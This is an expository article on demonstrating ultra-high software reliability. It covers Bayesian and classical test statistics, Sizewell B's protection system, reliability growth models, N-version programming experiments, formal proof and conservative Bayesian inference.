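An assessor with no prior knowledge ought to count as having no earlier experience, which suggests making a and b as small as possible. Unfortunately this breaks down when the test shows no failures. The posterior is then proportional to 1/λ, a curve with an infinite area under it, and it gives no predictions at all. Littlewood and Strigini therefore used the flat prior, with a = 1 and b = 0, for which the formula reduces to

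R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a failure-free test of any length, a system has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. An assessor who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours.

With a flat prior, an assessor needs 9t hours of failure-free testing to be 90% sure that a system will survive the next t hours, and 99t hours to be 99% sure. Littlewood and Strigini illustrated the one-in-a-billion target with a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies about 100 million hours in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that one of the fleet's systems will not fail during those hours, the assessor would need 900 million failure-free hours, or nine fleet lifetimes.

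Testing for 460,500 hours without a failure gives 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one per 100,000 hours. People sometimes confuse this confidence bound with a prediction of failure-free operation. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, for example, describes nearly 500,000 failure-free hours as giving 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. With a flat prior, the chance of running for another 100,000 hours without a failure after 460,500 failure-free hours is 460,500 / 560,500, or 82%. A 99% chance would take 9.9 million failure-free hours, more than twenty times as much testing.

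The flat prior is also a questionable way to represent ignorance. If the possible rates run from zero to one failure per hour, a flat prior puts 99.9% of the assessor's belief on rates worse than one in 1,000 hours, which is a harsh starting point for carefully built software. The Jeffreys prior, also commonly used to represent ignorance, has a = ½ and b = 0. After the same failure-free test, it gives a 71% chance of running as long again without failure, compared with 50% under the flat prior. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and cite such conflicts as a reason to state prior knowledge wherever there is some.

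### Why the two methods nearly agree

With the flat prior, the classical and Bayesian answers match exactly when testing is measured in hours of operation. After t failure-free hours, the posterior probability that the failure rate is below λ₀ is 1 − e^(−λ₀t). At 95% confidence, the classical method sets e^(−λ₀t) to 0.05, which makes that posterior probability 95%. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, proved that the two answers match for any number of failures.

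For demands, the Bayesian method with a flat prior needs one fewer failure-free test than the classical method. The flat prior has the same effect as one extra success, so the posterior probability that the pfd is below p₀ after n failure-free demands is 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹. For 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³, the exponent (n in the classical formula, n + 1 in the Bayesian one) must be at least ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,602.9. The classical method therefore needs 4,603 demands and the Bayesian method needs 4,602.

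Other priors usually give similar numbers, because the test result enters both methods only through e^(−λt), the probability of no failures in t hours. This probability is 0.90 at a rate of 0.1/t, so the result barely affects belief in that rate. It is 0.37 at 1/t, 0.05 at 3/t and 0.00005 at 10/t. A failure-free test therefore rules out rates much above 1/t but is little evidence against rates much below it. An assessor whose initial belief is spread over a wide range will end up with an upper limit of a few times 1/t. For example, the 95% limit is 1.9/t with the Jeffreys prior and 3.0/t with the flat prior.

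The agreement ends when the assessor starts with strong beliefs. An assessor whose prior is equivalent to a million failure-free hours will, after another thousand hours without failure, claim a limit of 3 / 1,001,000 failures per hour, although the test supplied only about a thousandth of the evidence.

### Sizewell B

Testers could reach the reliability target for the Sizewell B reactor's protection system. In October 1991 an energy minister told the British Parliament that the reactor would have two protection systems, a primary one that used computers and a secondary one that did not (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The nuclear inspectorate would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, use the primary system's software without an acceptable safety case.

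The engineers analysed the primary system's roughly 100,000 lines of code and tested it intensively before licensing. But Littlewood reports that the tests did not follow the operational profile, so nobody could calculate a pfd from them. The decision to relax the required pfd from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ was therefore based on expert judgement, and the plant could tolerate the weaker figure partly because it had a simple hard-wired backup.

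Statistical testing came afterwards. Littlewood and Wright describe a utility that volunteered to show its regulator, independently of licensing, that a reactor's primary protection system had a pfd of 10⁻³ or better. They do not name the reactor, but the details fit Sizewell B. The utility could simulate realistic demands. Engineers listed the types of emergency, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and gave each type a probability. They then picked a type at random and drew its details at random, such as the size and position of the break. All parties accepted that they could tell whether the system had responded correctly. The agreed test was 5,000 demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,602 needed for 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻³ or better.

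A test of this size is manageable. If each simulated demand took ten minutes, 4,602 of them would take 32 days. Demonstrating the original 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 demands, or 320 days. Littlewood wrote in 2000 that "such a test was conducted" for Sizewell B, but it is unclear whether he meant the smaller or the larger number of demands.

Sizewell B is an example of Butler and Finelli's exception. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, 4,602 simulated demands represent 4,602 years of operation, and a pfd of 10⁻³ means one failed shutdown per 1,000 years, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour. A flight control system would need more than 4,000 years of continuous failure-free running to support the same hourly rate with the same confidence. Because the reactor's software has to act much less often and has a second system behind it, it does not have to be better than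 the aircraft's.

Littlewood and Strigini cite 1991 draft guidance from British regulators that ruled out assuming a pfd better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. The nuclear industry still uses statistical testing. Kuball (2024), in slides for the operator EDF Energy, lists it among the ways to build confidence in a device, with random tests drawn from the operational profile and an oracle that detects every failure. *GDA Issue GI-UKEPR-CI-02*, from the British nuclear regulator ONR, calls for such testing on the final version of the protection system software for the UK EPR, a later reactor design.

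### After a failure and a fix

If demand number 1,000 fails, the testers could still reach a 99% classical bound of 10⁻³ on the pfd by leaving the fault in place and completing 6,636 demands in total with no further failures. But no regulator would license a protection system with a known fault, so the developer has to fix it, and the parties then have to agree on a new test.

In the case that Littlewood and Wright studied, the regulator proposed to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the original test. He considered this conservative because it gave no credit for the demands that had succeeded before the failure, but it also ignores the failure. A system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ has a 1% chance of passing a test of 4,603 demands, so a developer who could repeat the test without limit would eventually pass even if the fixes achieved nothing.

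They proposed counting all the evidence instead. With a flat prior, 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³ takes 4,602 demands if there are no failures, 6,635 in total if there is one, and 8,402 if there are two. After a failure on demand 1,000, the repaired system must handle another 5,635 demands without failing, which is a harder test than the original 4,602. If the failure comes on the last of the 4,602 demands, only 2,033 more are necessary. If it comes on demand 2,033, the remaining test is as long as the original.

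A developer who nearly passed the first test thus gets an easier second one. Littlewood and Wright disliked this result, which they attributed to how the regulator had stated the requirement. A 99% bound doesn't limit how high the pfd could be within the remaining 1% of belief. If that 1% is on a pfd of 0.5, it adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the chance of failure on the next demand, which is five times the bound. Littlewood and Wright preferred to require a stated probability that a specified number of future demands will all succeed.

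An 82% chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands also takes 4,602 failure-free demands at the start, so it makes a fair comparison:

| First failure on demand | Further demands under the pfd bound | Further demands under the prediction requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,680 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,681 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,648 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 5,079 |

Under the prediction requirement, the second test is always longer than the first. This is because, with a flat prior, the assessor's expected pfd after r failures in N demands is (r + 1) / (N + 2). One failure doubles the numerator, so N has to roughly double to bring the expected pfd back to where it was. Each further failure requires about one more full-length test.

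In the reactor case, for convenience, the engineers generated all the demands beforehand and ran them in batches, one type of emergency at a time. They could not stop at the first failure, because the order was no longer random. Littlewood and Wright's totals still applied because they depend only on how many demands the system has handled and how many it has failed. One failure in the first 4,602 demands would require 2,033 more under the bound, and another failure among those would require 1,767 more.

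All these rules assume that the pfd is the same before and after the fix. This is pessimistic if the fix works, although removing one fault may improve the pfd very little. It is optimistic if the fix introduces a worse fault, and Littlewood and Wright say they had no model for that possibility. Three years later Littlewood recommended treating a repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free operation since the last fix, which is close to what the regulator had proposed.

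The two positions address different dangers. An early failure is evidence that the developers did poor work, and restarting the test ignores that evidence. A late fix may have added a fault that the earlier demands could not have revealed, and a short second test gives little protection against it. Taken alone, the 2,033 demands after a failure at the last moment would support 99% confidence only in a pfd below about 0.0023. The prediction requirement covers both dangers reasonably well, since it always requires a longer test than restarting would, but a developer whose fixes often introduce new faults would need an even longer test.

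## Why debugging records, redundant versions and good process do not close the gap

Littlewood and Wright's rules for retesting a repaired program give no credit for the repair. Most repairs probably help, so a developer with a long record of fixes might reasonably want credit for the trend in reliability. Engineers have proposed giving this credit to avoid the billions of hours of testing. They have also proposed running several versions of a program and voting on their outputs, relying on a development method with a good record, and proving the program correct.

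### Extrapolating from a debugging record

A reliability growth model is a formula fitted to a program's history of failures and fixes. Testers run the program until it fails, remove the fault and run it again. If the time between failures grows, the model extends the trend to estimate the failure rate of the latest version. Littlewood and Strigini called these models the most mature techniques for assessing software, and reported that the models often predict well when the reliability target is modest.

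Butler and Finelli worked out what would happen if testers used such a model to reach an ultra-high target. Their data came from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who debugged six programs and recorded the failure probability per input at each stage. The rounded figures for program A1 were:

| Fixes made | Chance of failing on an input | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | – |
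| 2 | 10.7% | 9.2 times |
| 3 | 0.260% | 41 times |
| 4 | 0.210% | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 0.118% | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 0.077% | 1.5 times |

Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these values:

ln(p) = 0.2358 − 1.415 × n

Each fix therefore multiplies the failure probability by e^(−1.415) = 0.24. The target, from their flight control example, was 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line first drops below this target at n = 24, so testers must find and remove 23 bugs. The 23rd causes a failure with probability 9.38 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, or once in about 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, testers would wait 3.4 × 10⁵ years on average to see it. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

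A better model would not help much. The last bug that testers have to remove always has a rate just above the target, so finding it takes almost as long as the 1.14 million years needed here to see a failure at the target rate. A better model would only let testers skip checking the program after the final fix, which for A1 would make the wait at most about four times shorter.

The fitted line also overstates how much A1 improved between the third and sixth rows of the table. The failure probability fell by a factor of 3.4, whereas the line implies a factor of 70. If later fixes helped only as much as the three between those rows, the program would need about 65 more fixes instead of 18.

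Testing takes too long even for a system that receives only one input a minute. With a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and tests that run 1,000 times faster than real time, Butler and Finelli found that the last bug would take between 19 and 66 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern at much lower reliability, in failure data from the testing of a command and control system. At intervals they used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure, then compared it with the total test time so far:

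| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 71 |

The program kept improving, but each improvement required proportionally more testing. Littlewood and Strigini attributed this to faults causing failures at different rates. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones are harder to find and less worth removing. The two cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault adds about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is 23 times the aviation limit for a catastrophic condition, and testers would need 5,000 years on average to find it.

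Most growth models also assume that every fix works, although a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. There is evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because a fix becomes as likely to do harm as good.

### Voting between separately written versions

Engineers make hardware reliable by duplicating it. An aircraft with three independent hydraulic systems can lose one and keep flying. N-version programming applies this idea to software. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority answer.

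Butler and Finelli showed why this looks so promising. Suppose each of three versions fails with probability p = 10⁻⁶ each time it runs. The voted system fails when at least two versions fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, any particular pair fails together with probability p², and there are three pairs, so

P(system fails) = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

If the program runs once a second, or 3,600 times an hour, the multi-version system's failure rate is 3 × 10⁻¹² × 3,600 = 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, compared with 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour for a single version. By the rule of three, testers need about three million failure-free runs to support a per-run failure probability p of 10⁻⁶ for one version, which takes five weeks at one run a second. Five weeks of testing on each version would thus seem to support a system failure rate that should take tens of thousands of years to demonstrate.

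Nearly all of that gain comes from the assumption of independence. Without it, the formula is

P(system fails) = P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2 × P(all three fail)

The last term corrects for counting a triple failure three times. Nobody can calculate the joint probabilities from each version's reliability alone. Butler and Finelli put the possible failure rate of the voted system between zero and about 10⁻² per hour.

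The probability of joint failures therefore has to be measured. The system fails whenever two versions fail together, so the joint failure probability of each pair can't exceed the system's failure probability. If the system's limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ per run, each pair must stay below that too. Demonstrating this takes about 1.1 × 10¹³ runs without a joint failure, or three billion hours, as long as testing the whole system directly.

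A long test can make independence look much better supported than it is. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour, so independent versions would fail together about 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. Suppose two versions actually fail together 10⁻⁷ times per hour. In 100 years (876,000 hours), testers would expect about nine failures of each version and 0.09 joint failures, so they would have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

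### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Until the mid-1980s nobody had designed an experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities, working separately, write 27 Pascal programs from one specification. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

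The experimenters then ran every program on the same million randomly generated inputs. Their oracle was a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the oracle's.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such inputs. This estimate comes from multiplying the two failure probabilities in each of the 351 pairs, adding the products, and scaling to a million inputs. The observed number was about ten times that, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Independence also implies less than one input on which three or more programs fail, but there were 704, including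 two on which eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The latter mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

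Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, all proponents of N-version programming, objected strongly that the programming process had been casual, the problem small and the acceptance tests inadequate. They pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, in which only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

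Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not test independence. A voter compares outputs, and many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. They could find no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were independent. They also defended the quality of their programs, which had an average failure probability of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been deliberately difficult. They noted that the newer UCLA specification was 64 pages long and dictated many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

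A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA replicated the experiment with 20 programs from four universities and, according to Knight and Leveson, reached the same conclusion in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

The critics had a fair point that student programs of a few hundred lines are weak evidence about professional avionics, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. Voting did help in their experiment. On average, a group of three programs failed on 0.00004 of inputs, about 17 times less often than a single program. But if the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on roughly 0.000001 of inputs, so assuming independence gave a prediction more than 30 times too optimistic.

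Experiments can show that versions of an unreliable program do not fail independently, but Butler and Finelli pointed out that better experiments could not have settled the question for ultra-reliable systems. Experimenters have to see joint failures to test independence, so the voted system must fail fairly often. If three versions each fail 10⁻⁴ times per hour and fail together 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the experimenters would need more than 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of seeing a joint failure.

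### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their developers never communicate and make no identical mistakes. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a model by Eckhardt and Lee that explains this by the difficulty of each input, meaning the chance that a program from a randomly chosen team will fail on it.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each team's program has a 10% chance of failing on any one of them. No program ever fails on the rest. Then

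- one program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001;
- two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001;
- independence would predict 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

The teams in this example work completely separately, yet their programs fail together 100 times as often as independence implies. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.1% to 10%. In general, the probability that both fail is p² plus the variance of the difficulty across inputs. Failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, which seems very unlikely for any real problem.

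Littlewood and Miller later extended the model so that teams could find different inputs hard, perhaps because their tools have different strengths. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if one team is strong where the other is weak, so in principle two such programs could fail together less often than independent ones. However, an assessor would have to know the covariance very precisely to claim a rate near 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini saw only two ways to estimate the dependence between versions. Testers can observe joint failures directly, which takes too long, or look at earlier projects, which gives only modest confidence about the next one.

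Diverse programs are still useful for detecting errors. When Knight and Leveson wrote, the Airbus A310 had two different programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed. This works when stopping is safe, but it gives no protection when both programs are wrong in the same way. Testers who check two versions' outputs against each other also miss these shared failures.

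Cost long discouraged people from writing many versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that large language models have made programs cheap enough to revive experiments with N-version programming. More versions don't remove the effect of hard inputs, and versions written by one model may well have more in common than those written by separate human teams.

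### Relying on the development method

Another argument is that a program must be reliable because its developers used a method that has always worked. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much evidence such a record provides. Let p be the probability that the method produces a program that meets its target, and assume that each project is an independent trial with the same p. An assessor who knows nothing about the method starts with a flat prior on p.

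The probability of n successes in n projects is pⁿ, so the posterior is proportional to pⁿ. The probability that the next project succeeds is the posterior average of p:

E(p) = ∫ p × pⁿ dp / ∫ pⁿ dp = (1 / (n + 2)) / (1 / (n + 1)) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

| Successful projects | Probability that the next succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 85.7% |
| 10 | 91.7% |
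| 98 | 99% |

If all ten programs built with a method have met their targets, the assessor should still expect about a one in twelve chance that the next one misses. A strong prior belief in the method would lower that chance, but then the record would have contributed very little to the estimate.

The assumptions are also generous. Success means achieving ultra-high reliability, and nobody can know whether the earlier programs did so until they have run for an enormous number of hours. For most methods, n is therefore close to zero. Projects also differ, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces.

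The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) similarly concluded that better processes can lead to better software, but that the link is too weak to count as evidence that a particular program is dependable. It warned that "even an organization with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software". The report wanted developers to state what a system must do and provide direct evidence that it does so, instead of showing that they had followed a prescribed process such as DO-178.

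Littlewood and Strigini expected only a modest gain from combining a good process record with a failure-free test. Suppose ten earlier programs from the same process all met their targets, leaving a 1/12 chance that a new one misses its target, and that a program that misses fails once in a million hours. The new program then runs 30,000 hours without failing. A program that misses its target would do this with probability e^(−0.03) ≈ 97%, and one that meets it almost certainly would, so the test lowers the chance of a miss only from 8.3% to 8.1%.

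### What a proof covers

Formal proof uses mathematics to show that a program meets a precise specification. A successful proof covers every input the specification allows, including those that tests would be unlikely to reach, so it avoids billions of hours of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini identified two sources of doubt that remain after a proof. First, the person or program that produces the proof may make a mistake. They expected better techniques to reduce this risk greatly, but noted that an assessor who learns that a proof is wrong still has no idea whether the failure rate is high or low. The second source is more fundamental, because a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and this description may not match the world.

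The National Research Council illustrates the mismatch with an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy winds in September 1993. To prevent reverse thrust in the air, the software disabled it unless both main landing gears were compressed. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, then ran off the runway and hit an embankment, killing one of the pilots. The software had met its specification perfectly. The designers had wanted to disable reverse thrust only in flight, and had assumed that an aircraft without both gears compressed must be flying. (The official report noted the software's deficiencies but blamed the crew for not abandoning the landing.)

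A proof of that software would have succeeded, because the error was in the assumption about landing gear. Bridge engineers can add a safety margin to cover differences between their model and reality, but software usually has no equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problems.

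### Designing systems that need less

Butler and Finelli saw two options, neither of them appealing. Engineers could lower the reliability requirement to a level that tests can demonstrate, or stop trying to establish the number by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the surrounding system so that its safety does not depend on ultra-reliable software. Their advice was to:

- keep designs simple and change trusted ones in small steps;
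- put the safety functions in separate, simple subsystems, as independent as possible of the main control system;
- analyse the design for dangerous failures specifically, instead of for every departure from normal behaviour.

They noted that aviation was moving the other way, with plans to combine all of an aircraft's software in a few large computers. They accepted that avoiding a computer is usually not an option when it does something new and valuable, such as protecting against pilot error. The decision to use it should then weigh its benefits against the modest reliability that anyone can demonstrate.

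Designers have to decide early how much a backup system will cover. Littlewood contrasted the Airbus A320, whose pilots would have only the rudder and tail trim if all the flight control computers failed, with the Sizewell B reactor, which had a simple backup that could handle most emergencies but not all. By the time it became clear that a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ would be hard to justify for the reactor's main software, extending the backup would have caused considerable delay. The recalculation that made 10⁻³ acceptable rescued the project "somewhat fortuitously".

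Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011 and thought their basic message still held. Requirements had become stricter without matching progress in demonstrating that systems met them. The protection system for the proposed UK EPR reactor needed a pfd of 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻⁷ at Sizewell B (presumably for its two protection systems together, since the requirement for the primary one alone was 10⁻⁴). Methods of proof had improved, but nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

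Littlewood and Strigini also disagreed with two responses to the impossibility of demonstrating 10⁻⁹. Some engineers wanted to abandon probabilities for design faults altogether, while others cited the 1993 argument to defend certifying software without quantifying its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that a calculation showing little ground for confidence is useful to the people who have to decide. They rejected the fixed limits of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that others had attributed to them, because what an assessor can claim depends on the system and the evidence. They said that if they rewrote the 1993 paper, they would mainly put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim.

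## Conservative Bayesian inference from partly stated prior beliefs

Testing, process records and proofs each support only modest reliability claims, so assessors want to combine them. In principle they can do this with Bayesian inference, turning what they know about a system's design and development into a prior and updating it with the test results. But this needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible pfd, and nobody has a defensible opinion about all of those. Bishop and colleagues note that it is hard to get experts to state even one or two points.

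### What a complete prior assumes

Assessors usually pick a convenient curve that fits the beliefs the expert has stated. Suppose an expert says only that they are 90% sure a shutdown system's pfd is below 10⁻⁴. An exponential curve that fits this gives a one in ten billion chance that the pfd is above 10⁻³. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 10⁻⁵ fits equally well but gives a 0.5% chance, which is about 50 million times higher. Nothing the expert said favours either curve. With either one, an assessor could claim 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³ without running any tests.

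Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a curve chosen this way adds assumptions nobody has justified. These assumptions can determine the result when a test has produced few or no failures, though they do little harm when there are enough data to outweigh them.

One such case is the prior in Littlewood and Strigini's million-hour example that gives the program a 45.8% chance, before any testing, of running a million hours without failure. They also tried a gamma prior with a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, which puts that chance at 49.9% and amounts to assuming 332,333 hours of experience that nobody observed.

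The problem is not specific to gamma curves. To run for 1,001,000 hours, a program must survive the test and then another million hours, so for any prior

P(survives 1,001,000 hours) = P(passes the test) × P(survives a million more, given that it passed)

If an assessor thought the program was 92% likely to pass the test, and wants a pass to make them 50% confident that it will complete 1,001,000 failure-free hours, they must already have been 46% confident of this before the test. Passing the test can add a lot of confidence only if the assessor thought the program would probably fail.

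In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, not a full prior distribution. Infinitely many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and CBI finds the one that gives the claim the least support after updating. If the stated beliefs are sound, the assessor's full prior, whatever it is, would support the claim at least as well.

### The chance of failure on the next demand

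Bishop and colleagues published the first result of this kind in 2011 to examine informal reasoning they had seen in safety cases. In this reasoning, an assessor who needs a pfd of 10⁻³ collects evidence until they are highly confident of 10⁻⁵, then treats 10⁻³ as certain because it is a much weaker claim.

Bishop and colleagues thought something similar had happened at Sizewell B, where people seemed to argue that they were reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴ and could therefore treat 10⁻³ as the true figure. Nobody had said how confident they were or what to do with the remaining doubt. A study group on nuclear safety later discussed a principle of "as confident as reasonably practicable", to go with the British principle of keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable, but nobody had adopted it when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

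Their assessor is prepared to make one statement, which is that the pfd is at most y with probability 1 − x. The number that a wider safety case needs is the expected pfd, which is the assessor's probability that the system will fail on the next demand. The worst case takes two steps:

1. The assessor has 1 − x of belief somewhere between 0 and y. The expected pfd is highest if all of it is at y.
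2. The remaining x is somewhere between y and 1. The expected pfd is highest if all of it is at 1, meaning a system that always fails.

The worst-case expected pfd is therefore

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁵, this is 0.01 + 0.00001 − 0.0000001 = 0.0100099, or about 10⁻². That is ten times worse than the 10⁻³ the assessor needs, even though they are 99% sure of a pfd a hundred times better than 10⁻³.

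Better engineering alone would not help, because the result can never be smaller than the doubt x. With x = 0.01, the assessor could claim only 0.01 even if y were 0. To make a safe claim of 10⁻³ from a belief in 10⁻⁴, as at Sizewell B, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues considered the formula too conservative to be useful by itself.

### Adding failure-free demands

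A system that always fails cannot pass even one test, so the worst-case prior changes as soon as there is some evidence. Suppose the system handles n demands without failing. The worst-case prior still has two points, with 1 − x of the belief at y, but the doubt moves from 1 to some value z. The expected pfd after the test is then

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

Each candidate pfd counts in proportion to the prior belief in it and its chance of passing the test. A large z would be bad for the next demand, but such a system would almost certainly have failed already. A small z would easily pass the test but adds little risk. The worst z is in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

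z = w + (1 − w) / (n + 1)

where w is the worst-case expected pfd itself. The most damaging doubt is thus about 1/n above the final answer.

Bishop and colleagues proved that no prior is worse than the worst two-point prior. The expected pfd after the test is 1 − E[(1 − P)ⁿ⁺¹] / E[(1 − P)ⁿ], where P is the unknown pfd and E means the average over the prior. Gathering all the belief below y at the single point that leaves the numerator unchanged cannot decrease the denominator, by Jensen's inequality (a standard result about averages of curved functions), so it cannot lower the expected pfd. The same applies to the belief above y. So for any prior, some two-point prior is at least as bad.

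For y = 10⁻⁵, x = 0.01 and 4,602 failure-free demands, the worst z is 2.28 × 10⁻⁴, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. The weight at y is 0.99 × (1 − 0.00001)⁴⁶⁰² = 0.99 × 0.955 = 0.9455.
2. The weight at z is 0.01 × (1 − 0.000228)⁴⁶⁰² = 0.01 × 0.350 = 0.0035.
3. The expected pfd is (0.9455 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.0035 × 2.28 × 10⁻⁴) / (0.9455 + 0.0035) = 1.08 × 10⁻⁵.

The same test that gives 99% confidence in 10⁻³ without any prior belief has reduced the worst case from 10⁻² to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the improvement comes early:

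| Failure-free demands | Worst place for the doubt (z) | Worst-case expected pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| 10 | 0.091 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4,602 | 0.00023 | 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ |

When x is small, the worst-case expected pfd after n failure-free demands is close to y + 0.37x/n, where 0.37 is approximately 1/e. Bishop and colleagues give an example with 99% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0005, so x = 0.01 and y = 0.0005. Fifty failure-free demands reduce the worst case from 0.010495 to 0.000573, and the approximation gives 0.000574.

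The figure of 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ depends heavily on the prior belief. With a flat prior, the expected pfd after 4,602 failure-free demands is 1/4,604, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is twenty times higher. The demands are good evidence against a pfd of 10⁻² or 10⁻³, so they remove most of the doubt. They barely help distinguish a pfd of 10⁻⁵ from one of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and for that the assessor relies on whatever justified the 99%. The exact amount of doubt matters much less after the test than before it. An assessor who was only 90% sure of 10⁻⁵ would get 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, and one who was 50% sure would get 7 × 10⁻⁵.

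However long the test, the worst case never falls below y, because all the favourable belief stays at y. Bishop and colleagues thought that most experts would reject this after enough successful operation. The expert could state a second point closer to zero, but people are poor at estimating the extreme tails of a distribution. Alternatively, the expert could give some probability to the system having no faults, and the worst case would then fall towards zero.

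### How confident an assessor can be in a bound

Regulators often ask for confidence in a bound, such as 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³, instead of an expected value. Zhao and colleagues found the worst-case prior for such claims. They assume an assessor who has confidence θ that the pfd is at most ε, an engineering goal stricter than the bound b the assessor wants to claim.

Systems that meet the bound should be as unlikely as possible to pass the test, so the worst-case prior has θ at ε, the highest pfd that the stated belief allows. Systems that miss the bound should be as likely as possible to pass, so it has the other 1 − θ just above b. Any belief between ε and b would count in favour of the claim, so the worst-case prior has none there. After n failure-free demands, the confidence that the pfd is within the bound is

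θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

This is easier to use in the form of odds. The odds that the system meets the bound start at θ / (1 − θ), and each successful demand multiplies them by (1 − ε) / (1 − b), which is about 1 + (b − ε). For θ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1. A confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so the test must multiply them by 11:

n ≈ ln(11) / (b − ε) = 2.398 / (b − ε)

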